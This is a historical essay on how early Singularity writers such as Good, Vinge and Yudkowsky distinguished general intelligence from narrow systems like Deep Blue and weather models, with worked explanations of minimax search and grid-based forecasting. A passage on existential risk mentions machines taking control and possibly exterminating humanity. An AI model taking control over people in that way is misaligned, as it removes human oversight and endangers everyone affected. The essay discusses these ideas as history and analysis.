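# Why Early Singularity Writers Separated Intelligent Systems from Chess Engines and Weather Models

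## What did the early writers mean by the Singularity and by an intelligent system?

In the main sense used in its early literature, the Singularity is the point at which machines more intelligent than humans take over the work of making progress. The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, described the idea in several papers between 1959 and 1965. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, named it in the early 1980s. Over the next two decades, people argued about it in essays, on mailing lists and eventually at an institute with "Singularity" in its name.

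To the early Singularity writers, an intelligent system was a machine with general intelligence, which is the ability to handle many different kinds of problem, including kinds its designer did not foresee. They did not count the chess engines and weather models of their time, which were narrow systems. A narrow system is a program built or trained for one kind of task, and it cannot apply its skill to others, however great that skill is. A chess engine picks its move by searching through possible continuations of a game, and a weather model calculates how the atmosphere will change in short time steps.

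### From von Neumann's remark to Good's machine

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function stops behaving smoothly, as 1/*x* does at zero. It first appears in connection with technological progress in an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, *John von Neumann* (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in human life, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as people knew them.

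Ulam's sentence does not mention machines, so it gives little reason to read von Neumann's remark as a forecast of thinking machines, even though von Neumann had helped to design the first modern computers. The sentence follows von Neumann's worry that civilisation might one day lose interest in abstract science, and Ulam then turns to his friend's sense of humour. The evidence is also thin, because it is one paraphrased sentence in a memoir whose first draft Ulam had written "in haste" to meet a deadline, as Ulam (1957) told Robert Oppenheimer in a letter. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quoted the sentence as a precursor but thought that von Neumann meant ordinary progress and not the creation of superhuman minds, which Vinge considered central to the Singularity.

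In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The word "all" matters because machines had outdone every human at arithmetic, an intellectual activity, well before 1965. If Good had written "some", a desk calculator would have met the definition. Under Good's definition, the machine has to beat the best mathematician at mathematics, the best translator at translation, and so on through everything that people do with their minds.

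Good's argument depends on the machine surpassing people at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine than people could. Being unbeatable at chess doesn't imply that a machine can do this. Later writers use the term recursive self-improvement for a process in which a system improves its own design and the improved system is better at making the next improvement. Good called a fast version of this process, one that left human intelligence far behind, an "intelligence explosion".

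Strictly, this step in Good's argument requires only a machine that is superb at designing other machines, even if it can do nothing else. But Good does not seem to have expected such a specialist. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would have to handle ordinary language with great ease, partly so that its instructor could teach it quickly, and he suspected that natural language, or something close to it, was an essential ingredient of scientific imagination.

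In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) gave little weight to any single skill. Programs could already play draughts and prove elementary theorems, which no lizard can do, yet he wrote that the main problem was perhaps to make a machine whose latent intelligence matched a small lizard's. He thought a lizard's brain was small but the right kind of thing, and that getting from there to a human baby, and then to the baby Newton, was largely a matter of expense. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one.

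Good also allowed that he might be wrong and that machine intelligence might have a ceiling. In that case people would have to make do with machines "merely fantastically useful" for finding information and for other work that combines a little intelligence with an immense memory. He expected even these machines to transform research and trade, translate languages, and write music and poetry at great speed, though most of it would seem uninspired by the standard of gifted humans. In 1962, then, Good was separating machines that could set off an explosive development in science from machines that could not, and a machine could be useful and even write poetry but still belong to the second group.

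Chess programs had a modest place in this scheme. In the 1965 paper, Good justified them as a way to shed light on artificial intelligence without too much programming effort. But he pointed out that much of what looks like imagination to an amateur player is routine to a master, so a machine that had the routine might seem imaginative to onlookers and even to its programmer. He proposed shuffling the pieces on the back rank before each game, which by his count gives 1,440 starting positions and makes memorised openings useless. Without some such change, a computer might beat a grandmaster with a stored trap, which Good would have called a hollow victory.

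### Vinge's Singularity

Vinge came to the subject partly as a novelist. He could not write a believable story set a century ahead if people were about to create minds greater than their own. He first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, according to a later interview in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, and he published a short piece on it in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. Most later writers cite the essay he presented at a NASA symposium in 1993, which opens with the forecast that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence. Vinge added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

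Vinge saw four ways the Singularity might happen. Engineers might build computers that were "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network, together with its users, might "wake up" as a single intelligent entity. People might become so closely linked to computers that they could reasonably be called superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly. The intelligent system is a machine by itself only in the first case, so Vinge's Singularity is broader than Good's intelligence explosion. But every case produces a mind with greater general intelligence than a human's, so a better calculating device used by people whose own intelligence is unchanged does not qualify.

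This is why Vinge objected to calling an ultraintelligent machine a "tool". Good had called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge replied that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. Elsewhere in the essay, he used the word for the symbolic mathematics and computer-aided design programs of his day, which free people from drudgery.

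Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours running much faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a higher order. He did not think that speed alone would turn the first into the second. He suspected that a dog's mind running at enormous speed would gain no human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life.

Vinge showed most clearly what he did not mean by the Singularity when he described the future he expected if he was wrong. The brain might be far more powerful than most computer scientists believed, or the philosophical arguments against machine minds might be sound. In either case, hardware would keep improving for a while and then level off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the increasingly complicated work of designing it. The world would have some very powerful machines, and signal processing might be "awesome", but nothing would ever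 "wake up" and there would be no runaway. Vinge expected people to see this as a golden age, and he also called it an end of progress. Such a world could include chess engines of any strength and weather models of any accuracy.

"Awake" is an imprecise boundary because it could mean conscious or able to act without being told, which are different properties. In 1998 Vinge restated his idea without the word. He claimed that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that once it exists, progress will take forms that people find harder to understand than any past advance. He insisted that he did not mean that anything would become infinite. He used "Singularity" as a metaphor for a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description has to replace it.

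Vinge also described another way that hardware could improve faster than intelligence: the effectiveness of software might grow only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of its hardware. He called this "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Each doubling of hardware adds the same fixed amount to its logarithm, so exponential growth in hardware would produce only linear growth in what programs can do. Vinge did not claim that this principle was true, and he admitted that he had no measure of "effectiveness". But the scenario does show that he regarded raw computing power and intelligence as separate quantities that might grow at different rates.

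### The people and the forums

Much of the discussion took place on the mailing list of the Extropians, a movement of people who hoped that technology would remove the ordinary limits of human life, including ageing and death. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson complained that conversations about the Singularity rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it. He therefore invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's writings, and 13 did. Vinge answered them, and for two weeks in September 1998 anyone could join the argument on the Extropians list. Good was invited but did not comment. The 13 included Max More, a leading Extropian, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young self-taught writer on artificial intelligence.

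Hanson's symposium suggests that this circle largely took the possibility of human-level machines for granted. The objection Vinge heard most often elsewhere was that nobody could make a machine with a human-equivalent mind. He noticed that Hanson's commentators mostly did not raise it and instead attacked his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. Max More found human-level machines plausible and doubted only that much greater ones would quickly follow. Bostrom argued that even mature nanotechnology, the manufacture of goods molecule by molecule, would not bring a singularity without superintelligence, and Vinge agreed.

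Yudkowsky was the most enthusiastic of them. He thought the Singularity was both good and nearly inevitable. Vinge, who found this view appealing, remarked that many successful ideologies had combined the same two claims. In 2000 Yudkowsky and two supporters founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He also started the SL4 mailing list, named after "shock level four", the top of his scale for how startling people find a future technology. The institute's purpose changed as his views did. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a later paper by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, traces the institute's concerns to Good and describes its aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

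Writers in this tradition call such a catastrophe an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. The worry is older than the term. Turing said in 1951 that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as Muehlhauser recounts in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, thought that the explosion might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In 1965 he cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and valued an ultraintelligent machine at a million times as much, "although the sign is uncertain". Vinge listed physical extinction among the possible results and added that it might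 not be the most frightening one.

### Kurzweil and the wider sense

The best-selling book on the subject, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, used the word differently. Kurzweil meant a coming period, which he placed around 2045, when technological change would be so rapid and deep that it would transform human life irreversibly. Machine intelligence has a large part in his forecast, but it is one of several technologies following the same kind of curve. His meaning is closer to von Neumann's remark than to Good's machine. By 2007 Yudkowsky had divided Singularity talk into three schools: accelerating change, the event horizon beyond which prediction fails, and the intelligence explosion. LessWrong, a discussion site he later founded, associates them with Kurzweil, Vinge and Good respectively. This is a little unfair to Vinge, who thought prediction would fail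 but gave superhuman intelligence as the reason.

The confusion predates Kurzweil. The earliest example of it in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction is from a 1989 story by Marc Stiegler, in which a character credits Vinge with the idea of a time when technology changes so fast that people are overwhelmed trying to keep up. The character does not mention superhuman minds, the part of the idea that Vinge cared about most.

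The two meanings call for different evidence. If the Singularity is accelerating technology, then a stronger chess engine or a more accurate weather model is a small sign of its approach, like a faster chip or a cheaper gene sequence. If it is the arrival of a machine that surpasses people at everything, a program that surpasses them at one thing is much weaker evidence, and possibly none. A *New Yorker* article of April 2011, which the same dictionary quotes, mixed the two meanings. It listed games at which computers had beaten people, from tic-tac-toe and checkers to chess and the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, and concluded that, on the surface at least, Kurzweil's Singularity was getting closer all the time. The article defined that Singularity as the moment when artificial intelligence equals or outdoes humankind, which is nearer to Vinge's meaning, yet every item on the list was a victory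 at a single game.

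## Why did a program that beat the world chess champion not count as intelligent?

Chess was on the *New Yorker*'s list because of Deep Blue, an IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning world champion, by 3½ to 2½ in a six-game match in May 1997. Kasparov had won their first match, in February 1996, by 4 to 2. Many people had taken strong chess as a sign of a strong mind, but IBM denied that Deep Blue was intelligent. So did Yudkowsky, who was confident that truly intelligent machines were coming. The reasons people gave concerned how Deep Blue chose its moves and how little else it could do.

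### How Deep Blue chose a move

The basic method behind chess programs is older than the term "artificial intelligence". In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Claude Shannon (1950) described a program that lists every legal move, then every legal reply to each one, and so on, producing a branching set of moves called a search tree. In principle, a program could play perfectly by following every branch to the end of the game, but Shannon calculated that there are far too many branches. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a 40-move game gives about 10¹²⁰. A machine that checked a million of these lines every second would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

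Any usable program therefore has to stop after a few moves and estimate which side has the better position, using a formula called the evaluation function. Shannon's example gives 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It subtracts half a point for each weak pawn and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move. The score is White's total minus Black's. If White has a rook where Black has only a bishop, the difference is +2. If White also has one more weak pawn than Black and four more legal moves, the score becomes 2 − 0.5 + 0.4, or +1.9.

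The program then works back from the ends of the tree to the present position, using a rule called minimax. It takes the highest available score where White is to move and the lowest where Black is to move, because a competent opponent will choose whatever is worst for White. In Shannon's small example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, and Black's best replies leave White with +1, −7 and −6. The other six scores in this table are invented to complete the example.

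| White's move | Score after Black's reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +1 | +4 | +1 |
| B | +9 | −7 | +2 | −7 |
| C | −6 | +5 | 0 | −6 |

Move B would win the equivalent of a queen if Black blundered with reply 1. But Black can choose reply 2, so B is worth only −7. White plays A, which secures at least +1.

The program can reach this choice by scoring six positions instead of nine. It scores all three replies to A and finds that A guarantees +1. When it finds that reply 2 to B scores −7, it can skip reply 3, because B can no longer be better than A. The first reply to C also rules that move out, so the program skips the other two. Programmers call this shortcut alpha-beta pruning. It works best when the program examines good moves first, so in the order C, B, A, the program would have had to score eight positions. The Computer History Museum,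 in a history of game-playing programs, estimates that pruning could reduce the moves worth following in a chess position from as many as 38 legal moves to 6, and sometimes to 3.

Deep Blue ran on a 30-node IBM supercomputer with 16 chess chips in each node. Feng-hsiung Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, reported that these 480 chips provided most of its computing power. Each chip had its own circuits for generating moves, scoring positions and running the alpha-beta search. The machine examined about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes, roughly the average time for a tournament move.

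When Hsu designed an earlier machine, one of his original goals was to see what would happen if a leading chess computer ran a thousand times faster. If pruning leaves six moves to follow at each step, looking four steps further ahead multiplies the work by 6⁴, or 1,296. A thousandfold increase in speed would then let the computer look ahead slightly less than two more moves for each side.

Deep Blue's designers, Murray Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), credited its speed but also a complex evaluation function, a database of grandmaster games and a strong emphasis on "search extensions", which follow selected lines much deeper than the rest. Shannon had already explained that a program should not stop at the same depth everywhere, because if it stops just after White captures a queen, White seems to be a queen ahead even when Black is about to capture White's queen in return.

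### The argument on the Extropians list

In September 1999, two years after the match, Cameron Reilly (1999) asked about the machine on the Extropians list, in a message headed *Deep Blue - white paper*. He had been rereading *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), in which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that grandmasters had the advantage over computers because they saw a position in meaningful "chunks". Reilly wondered whether Deep Blue had won merely by doing more calculation.

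Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that in the end "it was simply brute force that crushed Kasparov", and that this feat could not be compared to cognition. He acknowledged some innovations in the shape of Deep Blue's search tree, which could follow single lines 60 moves ahead, but he called the program "an autonomic process that happened to play chess". "Autonomic" usually describes bodily functions, such as the heartbeat, that continue without thought.

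"Brute force" describes Deep Blue's advantage over earlier programs better than it describes the whole machine. According to the Computer History Museum, Deep Blue used mostly the same software techniques as programs of twenty years before and won mainly because it was faster. But its evaluation function also contained a great deal of human knowledge about chess, and with a poor evaluation function a fast search would only have found poor moves more quickly. Spike Jones (1999), another subscriber, thought that speed had made some difference and quoted the saying that quantity has a quality all its own. He also pointed out that Kasparov had resigned one game in a drawn position, and that a hundred-dollar program on a microcomputer found the draw within two minutes.

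In *Cognution*, Robert Bradbury (1999) challenged the word "cognition" the next morning. He argued that if Yudkowsky was right, much of what Bradbury himself did was not cognition either. When he wrote a program to add two numbers, he selected the "add" instruction and rejected "subtract". When he wanted to turn right, he rejected turning left, going straight on and reversing. He thought that even talking was a matter of selecting words. Most of this seemed to him to be brute-force pruning of a search tree.

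Bradbury conceded that Deep Blue hardly ever classified what it perceived or used those perceptions to revise its search. Its programmers had done that part of the thinking. He therefore proposed an experiment in which two copies of Deep Blue would play each other, each using its assessment of the positions to adjust how deeply it searched, what it pruned and how it selected moves. He thought this would be "something very close to 'AI'". AlphaZero, a later program that learned chess by playing against itself, partly realised the idea.

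Yudkowsky replied that most of what people do is conscious thought, reflexes acquired through earlier thought, or instinct and perception far more sophisticated than Deep Blue. He argued that Bradbury's pair of machines would not be intelligent because they would not be creative, have a model of themselves or be "capable of representing general content", which roughly means able to form ideas about things other than chess. They would have goals and a model of the world only in the sense that a thermostat does. A thermostat has a target temperature and a reading of the current one, much as Deep Blue had a score to maximise and a record of the board.

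Another subscriber objected that Yudkowsky said humans had wonderful abilities without proving that he had them himself. Yudkowsky answered that he was talking about Deep Blue, not computers in general. He thought it obvious that computers could be made to have all these abilities.

In a second thread that day, Yudkowsky extended the complaint to the whole field. Matt Gingell had said that Yudkowsky's plan for an artificial mind looked much like classical AI. Yudkowsky replied that he regarded "AI" and "transhuman AI" as entirely different fields. He thought AI researchers limited themselves to systems that a small team could build in a year, each handling a piece of one problem instead of a whole mind.

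In *Re: Singularity?*, Hal Finney (1999) suggested that conventional researchers were working on problems where progress was possible. He thought a large theoretical design without practical tests was very risky, because the further it went, the more likely it was to contain a mistake that would make the whole design fail.

Yudkowsky said he had nothing against practical tests or toy problems, but at some point researchers had to attack a toy problem with a complete toy mind. He then compared modern AI with a modern chess program, which he described as "Just a search tree" with no symbols, memory or reasoning.

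This was a caricature, because by 1999 the field also included speech recognition, computer vision and neural networks, none of which is just a search tree. Yudkowsky's claim that researchers were building parts and not whole minds was stronger, and Finney did not dispute it. Finney's objection was about how to make progress, and it exposed a problem with Yudkowsky's standard. If only a complete mind counts, researchers can't easily tell whether they are getting closer to one.

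### Method and scope

Yudkowsky's posts did not distinguish between two reasons for denying that Deep Blue was intelligent. They called it "brute force" and "autonomic", which describes its method, and said it could not represent general content, which concerns its scope. Drew McDermott's *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997) had already separated these reasons within days of the match. McDermott, who taught artificial intelligence, admitted that he had told his students a year earlier that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players.

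McDermott accepted the argument that Deep Blue's abilities were too narrow for it to count as very intelligent. It could win a game of chess, but it could not recognise a chess piece, pick one up or talk about the game it had just won. McDermott thought that intelligence was essentially the ability to respond creatively to a wide variety of situations. He called Deep Blue only "a 'little bit' intelligent", because it knew a tremendous amount about an incredibly narrow area.

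He rejected the argument that Deep Blue could not be intelligent because it searched "blindly" through millions of moves. He argued that any real explanation of intelligence must describe it in terms of smaller steps that are not themselves intelligent, because otherwise it explains nothing. A single neuron, for example, shows no intelligence. The individual steps inside a truly intelligent computer would therefore look just as blind as Deep Blue's.

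McDermott also distrusted people's reports of how they think. A grandmaster's skill might come mostly from comparing the position on the board with 10,000 positions he has studied. The right one would "just occur" to him, and onlookers would call it insight. If a computer made the same 10,000 comparisons, everyone could see how laborious the process was and would call it a trick. The same doubt applies to both sides of the later exchange on the Extropians list. Bradbury felt that he was pruning a search tree when he chose his words, and Yudkowsky was sure that he wasn't, but neither could observe what his brain was doing.

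McDermott argued that saying Deep Blue does not think about chess is like saying aeroplanes do not fly because they do not flap their wings. A year earlier, Hofstadter had used almost the same comparison to make the opposite point. In a *New York Times* report that The Spokesman-Review carried as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, he said that a machine could bypass deep thinking in chess "the way you can fly without flapping your wings". The analogy cannot show which of them is right, because McDermott likens thinking to flying, which a machine can do in its own way, while Hofstadter likens it to flapping, which a machine can do without.

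Hofstadter cared about how a program worked because he wanted to understand the human mind. In a later profile, Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he says we learn nothing from Deep Blue's success about how people play chess. That is a good reason for a cognitive scientist to find the machine uninteresting, but it has no bearing on what a machine might be able to do.

The program could only play chess, and for the Singularity this is the reason that matters. A program that played chess exactly as Kasparov does, with the same intuitions and plans, could not start Good's intelligence explosion if it could do nothing else. A program that searched blindly at enormous speed could start one, even though it doesn't think like a human, if it could solve any problem that way, including how to design a better computer.

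Participants in the Extropians discussion disagreed about whether blind search could ever have such scope. A few days in, Jones suggested that a fast enough computer with the right algorithms could use brute force to do everything that people do. Gingell (1999) replied that this underestimated how much computation is needed for problems that grow exponentially. He doubted that the galaxy held enough energy to break a cipher with a one-gigabyte key by brute force, and he thought that brute force might never work for the board game Go. Yudkowsky added that it takes a lot of brute force to get from recognising a good idea to originating one, and that somebody still has to program the ability to recognise it.

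His last point explains how Deep Blue's method limited its scope. The rules of chess determine every legal move, and people had written the formula that scored the resulting positions. An engineer who wants a better computer has no list of every possible design and no simple formula for scoring a half-finished one. A machine that searches blindly can still be intelligent, but if it depends on people for its moves and scores, it can work only on problems for which people have supplied them.

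### Did the critics move the goalposts?

IBM's website said that Deep Blue did not use artificial intelligence, explaining that the machine did not learn about its opponent as it played and was less intelligent than the stupidest person. Willard McCarty (1997), in *Deep Blue and human intelligence*, posted the passage to Humanist, a mailing list on computing in the humanities, the day before the final game. One subscriber, an AI researcher, was indignant that anyone would deny his field credit for the victory. Steven DeRose (1997), in *Deep Blue, human intelligence and AI*, agreed with him and added that people commonly stopped counting a task as AI once a program had mastered it.

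Richard Korf made the case in more detail in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?* (1997), shortly before the rematch. He thought IBM had confused artificial intelligence with the imitation of human thinking. Researchers had developed evaluation functions and alpha-beta pruning in the 1950s, and chess was one of the field's original problems. Korf also described how AI kept losing credit for its successes. Once a branch such as expert systems became useful, the people in it stopped calling their work AI, and the field was left with its failures and untested ideas.

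Deep Blue was a product of AI research, as Korf said, but that does not make it an intelligent system in Good's sense. To show that critics changed their standard after it won, one has to find people who accepted chess as a test of intelligence and then rejected it when a machine passed.

Ernest Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* quotes Hofstadter's 1979 prediction that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might say that it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. By February 1996, when Deep Blue had won a single game against Kasparov, Hofstadter no longer believed that chess required general intelligence. He told the *Times*, "My God, I used to think chess required thought."

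This change was reasonable. Either Deep Blue had general intelligence or such chess did not require it, and there was independent evidence that Deep Blue did not have it. Davis pointed out that the program could not say what checkmate was, or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. It could only produce an extraordinarily good next move. So Hofstadter had learned something about chess. Shannon had made a related mistake when he hoped that solving chess would act as a "wedge" for problems such as translation and logical deduction, since the machine that beat the champion had chips that were useful only for chess.

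Hofstadter's next step is harder to defend. In 1979 he had put chess in the same class as composing music and writing literature, but now he said that music and literature required a soul and chess did not. He was applying his original claim to tasks that machines had not yet mastered, without explaining why it should hold up better for them.

Others never had to change their position. The philosopher John Searle told the same newspaper that human intelligence required consciousness and that Deep Blue was no more significant than a pocket calculator. No performance could have met his standard. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, called what Deep Blue did "thinking" because it combined fast calculation with an ability to discard useless moves. In 1957 he had predicted a computer champion within ten years. He now admitted that he had expected more selectivity and less brute force, so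 any revision he made was in the machine's favour. Shannon had foreseen both reactions in 1950, when he wrote that a successful chess program would force people either to accept that machines could think or to narrow their idea of thinking.

The charge of changing the standard after the match does not fit Good, who asked in 1965 for a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities. Deep Blue fell short of that. It is less clear whether the charge fits Yudkowsky, because he took his list of missing features from *Coding a Transhuman AI*, a design document he wrote after the match. The list is also hard to apply. Anyone can check whether a program plays games other than chess, but Yudkowsky gave no test in these posts for whether it is creative or has a model of itself.

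### Deep Blue joined to Kasparov

Yudkowsky had used Deep Blue to show how powerful a narrow skill could become inside a general mind a year before he dismissed it on the mailing list. He was answering Max More, who had expressed doubt in Hanson's symposium that human-level machines would quickly lead to much greater ones. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) argued that a machine with every human ability would be well beyond human level because it would also have the speed of an ordinary computer program.

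He asked his readers to imagine Deep Blue as part of Kasparov's mind. Kasparov could wonder "How can I put a queen here?" and go blank for a fraction of a second while the machine examined a million moves. If the two were more closely connected, he would not need to ask. His impression of each position would already reflect the results of a million continuations, and the dozen positions he thought about would be the most plausible ones five moves ahead. Kasparov could use the search to answer any question about the game that occurred to him, whereas Deep Blue on its own could only produce its next move.

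Yudkowsky then applied the idea to programming. People have a visual cortex that lets them picture shapes but nothing similar for computer code, so writing code is laborious for them. He imagined a machine with a "codic cortex" that perceived code as directly as people perceive objects. Such a machine could watch large parts of a program, possibly its own, as they ran and easily correct mistakes.

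The example is more persuasive for programming than for chess. A machine that can already beat Kasparov may gain little from his questions, but a programmer has to know what a program is for, which often requires knowing about things outside the code. Yudkowsky called the essay a series of educated guesses and repeatedly acknowledged that More could be right. He wrote that because all humans have roughly the same level of intelligence, that level might be a bottleneck for other minds too.

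He also viewed brute force more favorably in this essay than he would in 1999. He wrote that Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, had shown that enough computation in a simple search tree could produce qualitative improvements, and he expected human-level machines to contain search processes of their own. By this account, Deep Blue's search could have been part of an intelligent system, but Deep Blue lacked the other parts of a mind.

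## Why did a weather model not count, though it ran on the largest computers?

Early writing about the Singularity uses chess as an example more often, but weather forecasting is more relevant to one of Vinge's arguments for it. Vinge expected progress to speed up because computers would run simulations faster than brains can, and a weather model is a fast simulation of part of the world. By the late 1990s forecasters also had some of the world's largest computers. A Los Angeles Times (1997) ranking of the fastest machines put the British Meteorological Office's Cray third and the Fujitsu at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts eighth. The British machine had 840 processors and performed about 430 billion arithmetic operations a second, according to TOP500's *T3E900* entry. If computing power alone made a machine intelligent, this one would have been a strong candidate.

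### How a computer forecasts the weather

Numerical weather prediction means solving the equations of the atmosphere step by step on a grid. The program starts with measurements from ground stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites. These are unevenly scattered, so it blends them with an earlier forecast to estimate the wind, pressure, temperature and humidity at every grid point. The equations come from ordinary physics and describe how pressure differences push the air, how air carries heat and moisture, and how water vapour releases heat when it condenses. The program calculates how fast each quantity is changing, uses those rates to estimate the values a few minutes later, and repeats the calculation from the new values.

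Suppose the temperature is 10°C at one grid point and 6°C at the next point 100 km to the west, and a west wind is blowing at 10 metres a second. In ten minutes the air moves 6 km, or 6 per cent of the distance between the points, so the first point cools by 6 per cent of the 4-degree difference, to 9.76°C. A real model does a more elaborate calculation for every quantity at millions of points.

Some weather, such as a thundercloud, can fit between grid points 50 km apart, so modellers write approximate formulas to estimate cloud and rain from the average conditions nearby. These formulas, like Deep Blue's evaluation function, contain a good deal of human judgement.

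### The forecasts of 1950

Von Neumann, whose remark about a "singularity" Ulam had recorded, did much to start computer forecasting. *The ENIAC Forecasts* (Lynch, 2008) recounts that von Neumann became interested in turbulent fluids in the 1930s and saw that progress would require very fast automatic calculation. In 1946 the US Navy agreed to fund a meteorology project at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and von Neumann later persuaded the meteorologist Jule Charney to lead it. Von Neumann was also directing the construction of a computer there, but it was late, so in March 1950 the team used the army's ENIAC, a 30-ton machine with 18,000 valves.

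*Numerical Integration of the Barotropic Vorticity Equation* (Charney, Fjortoft and von Neumann, 1950) reported results from a model that tracked a single quantity, the height at which air pressure falls to 500 millibars. About half the atmosphere's mass lies below that height. The model left out heat and moisture. It assumed that moving air keeps its total spin, which is its own rotation plus the rotation it gets from the Earth. The grid had 19 by 16 points, 736 km apart on the map.

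The team chose this simple equation partly because it allowed longer time steps. In each step, the calculation spreads an influence only to nearby grid points. If a real wave could cross more than about one grid interval in that time, small errors may grow until they ruin the forecast. The full equations include gravity waves, which travel at about 300 metres a second, and Charney and colleagues calculated that these would require steps of about 15 minutes, or nearly a hundred for a one-day forecast. The simpler equation has no such waves. The team began with one-hour steps and found that three-hour steps, only eight a day, gave practically identical results.

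A 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours to compute, so ENIAC could just keep pace with the weather. Much of that time went on handling punched cards, about 100,000 of them for the four forecasts. The results encouraged meteorologists but were not very accurate. Lynch reconstructed the forecasts and found that predicting no change gave a smaller typical error than three of the four, though only slightly smaller for two of them. By another measure, how well a forecast captures the gradients that drive the wind, three of the four were clearly better than predicting no change. Weather services were making regular computer forecasts by the mid-1950s, according to NASA Earth Observatory's *Weather Forecasting Through the Ages*.

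Two years after the ENIAC runs, the Princeton machine could produce the same forecast in five minutes. Lynch ran the main calculation on a laptop in about 30 milliseconds, roughly three million times faster than in 1950. In the reconstruction of the first case, a storm over the United States still moved too slowly and had the wrong shape, as it had on ENIAC. The extra speed did not improve the forecast, because the program solved the same equation on the same coarse grid.

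### The price of detail

Forecasters normally use faster computers to run finer grids. If they halve the distance between points in all three dimensions, they need 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as many points. They usually have to halve the time step as well, which doubles the number of steps, so the finer forecast takes about 16 times as much arithmetic.

| Distance between points | Number of points | Number of steps | Total arithmetic |
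|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 km | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 25 km | 64 | 4 | 256 |
| 12.5 km | 512 | 8 | 4,096 |

*Amounts are multiples of those in the first row, with the vertical spacing halved each time too.*

Halving the grid spacing of a weather model takes sixteen times the computing power, or four doublings. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) estimated in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that computer capacity had doubled every two years after the war and was doubling every year by the late 1990s. Forecasters would wait eight years to halve the grid spacing at the first rate and four years at the second. A thousandfold increase in speed would have let a chess machine look about two moves further ahead for each side, but it would make a weather grid less than six times finer.

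A finer grid can matter a great deal to someone in the path of a storm. It can also let modellers drop some of their rough formulas, since a model with points 2 km apart can represent a large thundercloud directly. But the result is a more detailed forecast from essentially the same program, which cannot use the extra computing power to translate a letter or design a computer chip.

### Would faster simulation mean faster progress?

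Vinge began his argument with evolution, which is slow because natural selection tries out designs in the real world. People can solve many problems thousands of times faster by imagining what would happen if they acted. He thought machines that could run such "what if's" much faster still would put humanity in a situation as different from its past as people are from other animals.

In September 1998, during the open discussion on the Extropians list, Hanson quoted two versions of this argument and tried to state it exactly. He took it to mean that the rate of progress rises with the speed of the processors involved, and he saw two problems with that. Progress had accelerated enormously over the previous hundred thousand years, while human brains ran at the same speed. Over the previous century, computers had become vastly faster without much increase in the rate of progress, at least as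 economists measure it.

Hal Finney replied within hours that computer simulations could be faster, larger, more detailed and more realistic than anything a human mind could model, and gave Deep Blue as his example. He also doubted that the relationship was as simple as Hanson had described. He suggested that primitive simulation tools presumably made no significant difference below some threshold, and that the world's computers might not yet have reached it.

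The threshold would explain why fast computers had not already transformed the economy, but it also made Vinge's claim harder to test, because a supporter could always say that the threshold was still ahead. Finney's message was more useful in describing what would have to change. He expected the total power of computers to overtake that of human brains within a few decades, and he thought that problem-solving might then grow in proportion if people could give computers methods as powerful as their own. That condition is close to general intelligence, and a weather model does not meet it however fast it runs. Hanson found Finney's picture plausible but was not sure that it described Vinge's scenario. He pointed out that if total computing power kept growing at its current rate even after it dominated the economy, the result would be steady growth, doubling perhaps every two years, which might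 still be too slow for that scenario.

Damien Sullivan, another contributor, had a better example of simulation feeding progress. Engineers already used computers to simulate new chips before making them, and those chips then helped to design the next ones. Sullivan doubted that anyone could have built the chips of 1998 without this help. But in his account, the computer only evaluated complicated scenarios, which left people free to come up with ideas. He thought the next step was obvious, presumably that computers would supply the ideas too. Even then, he saw no reason why growth would be explosive rather than merely exponential.

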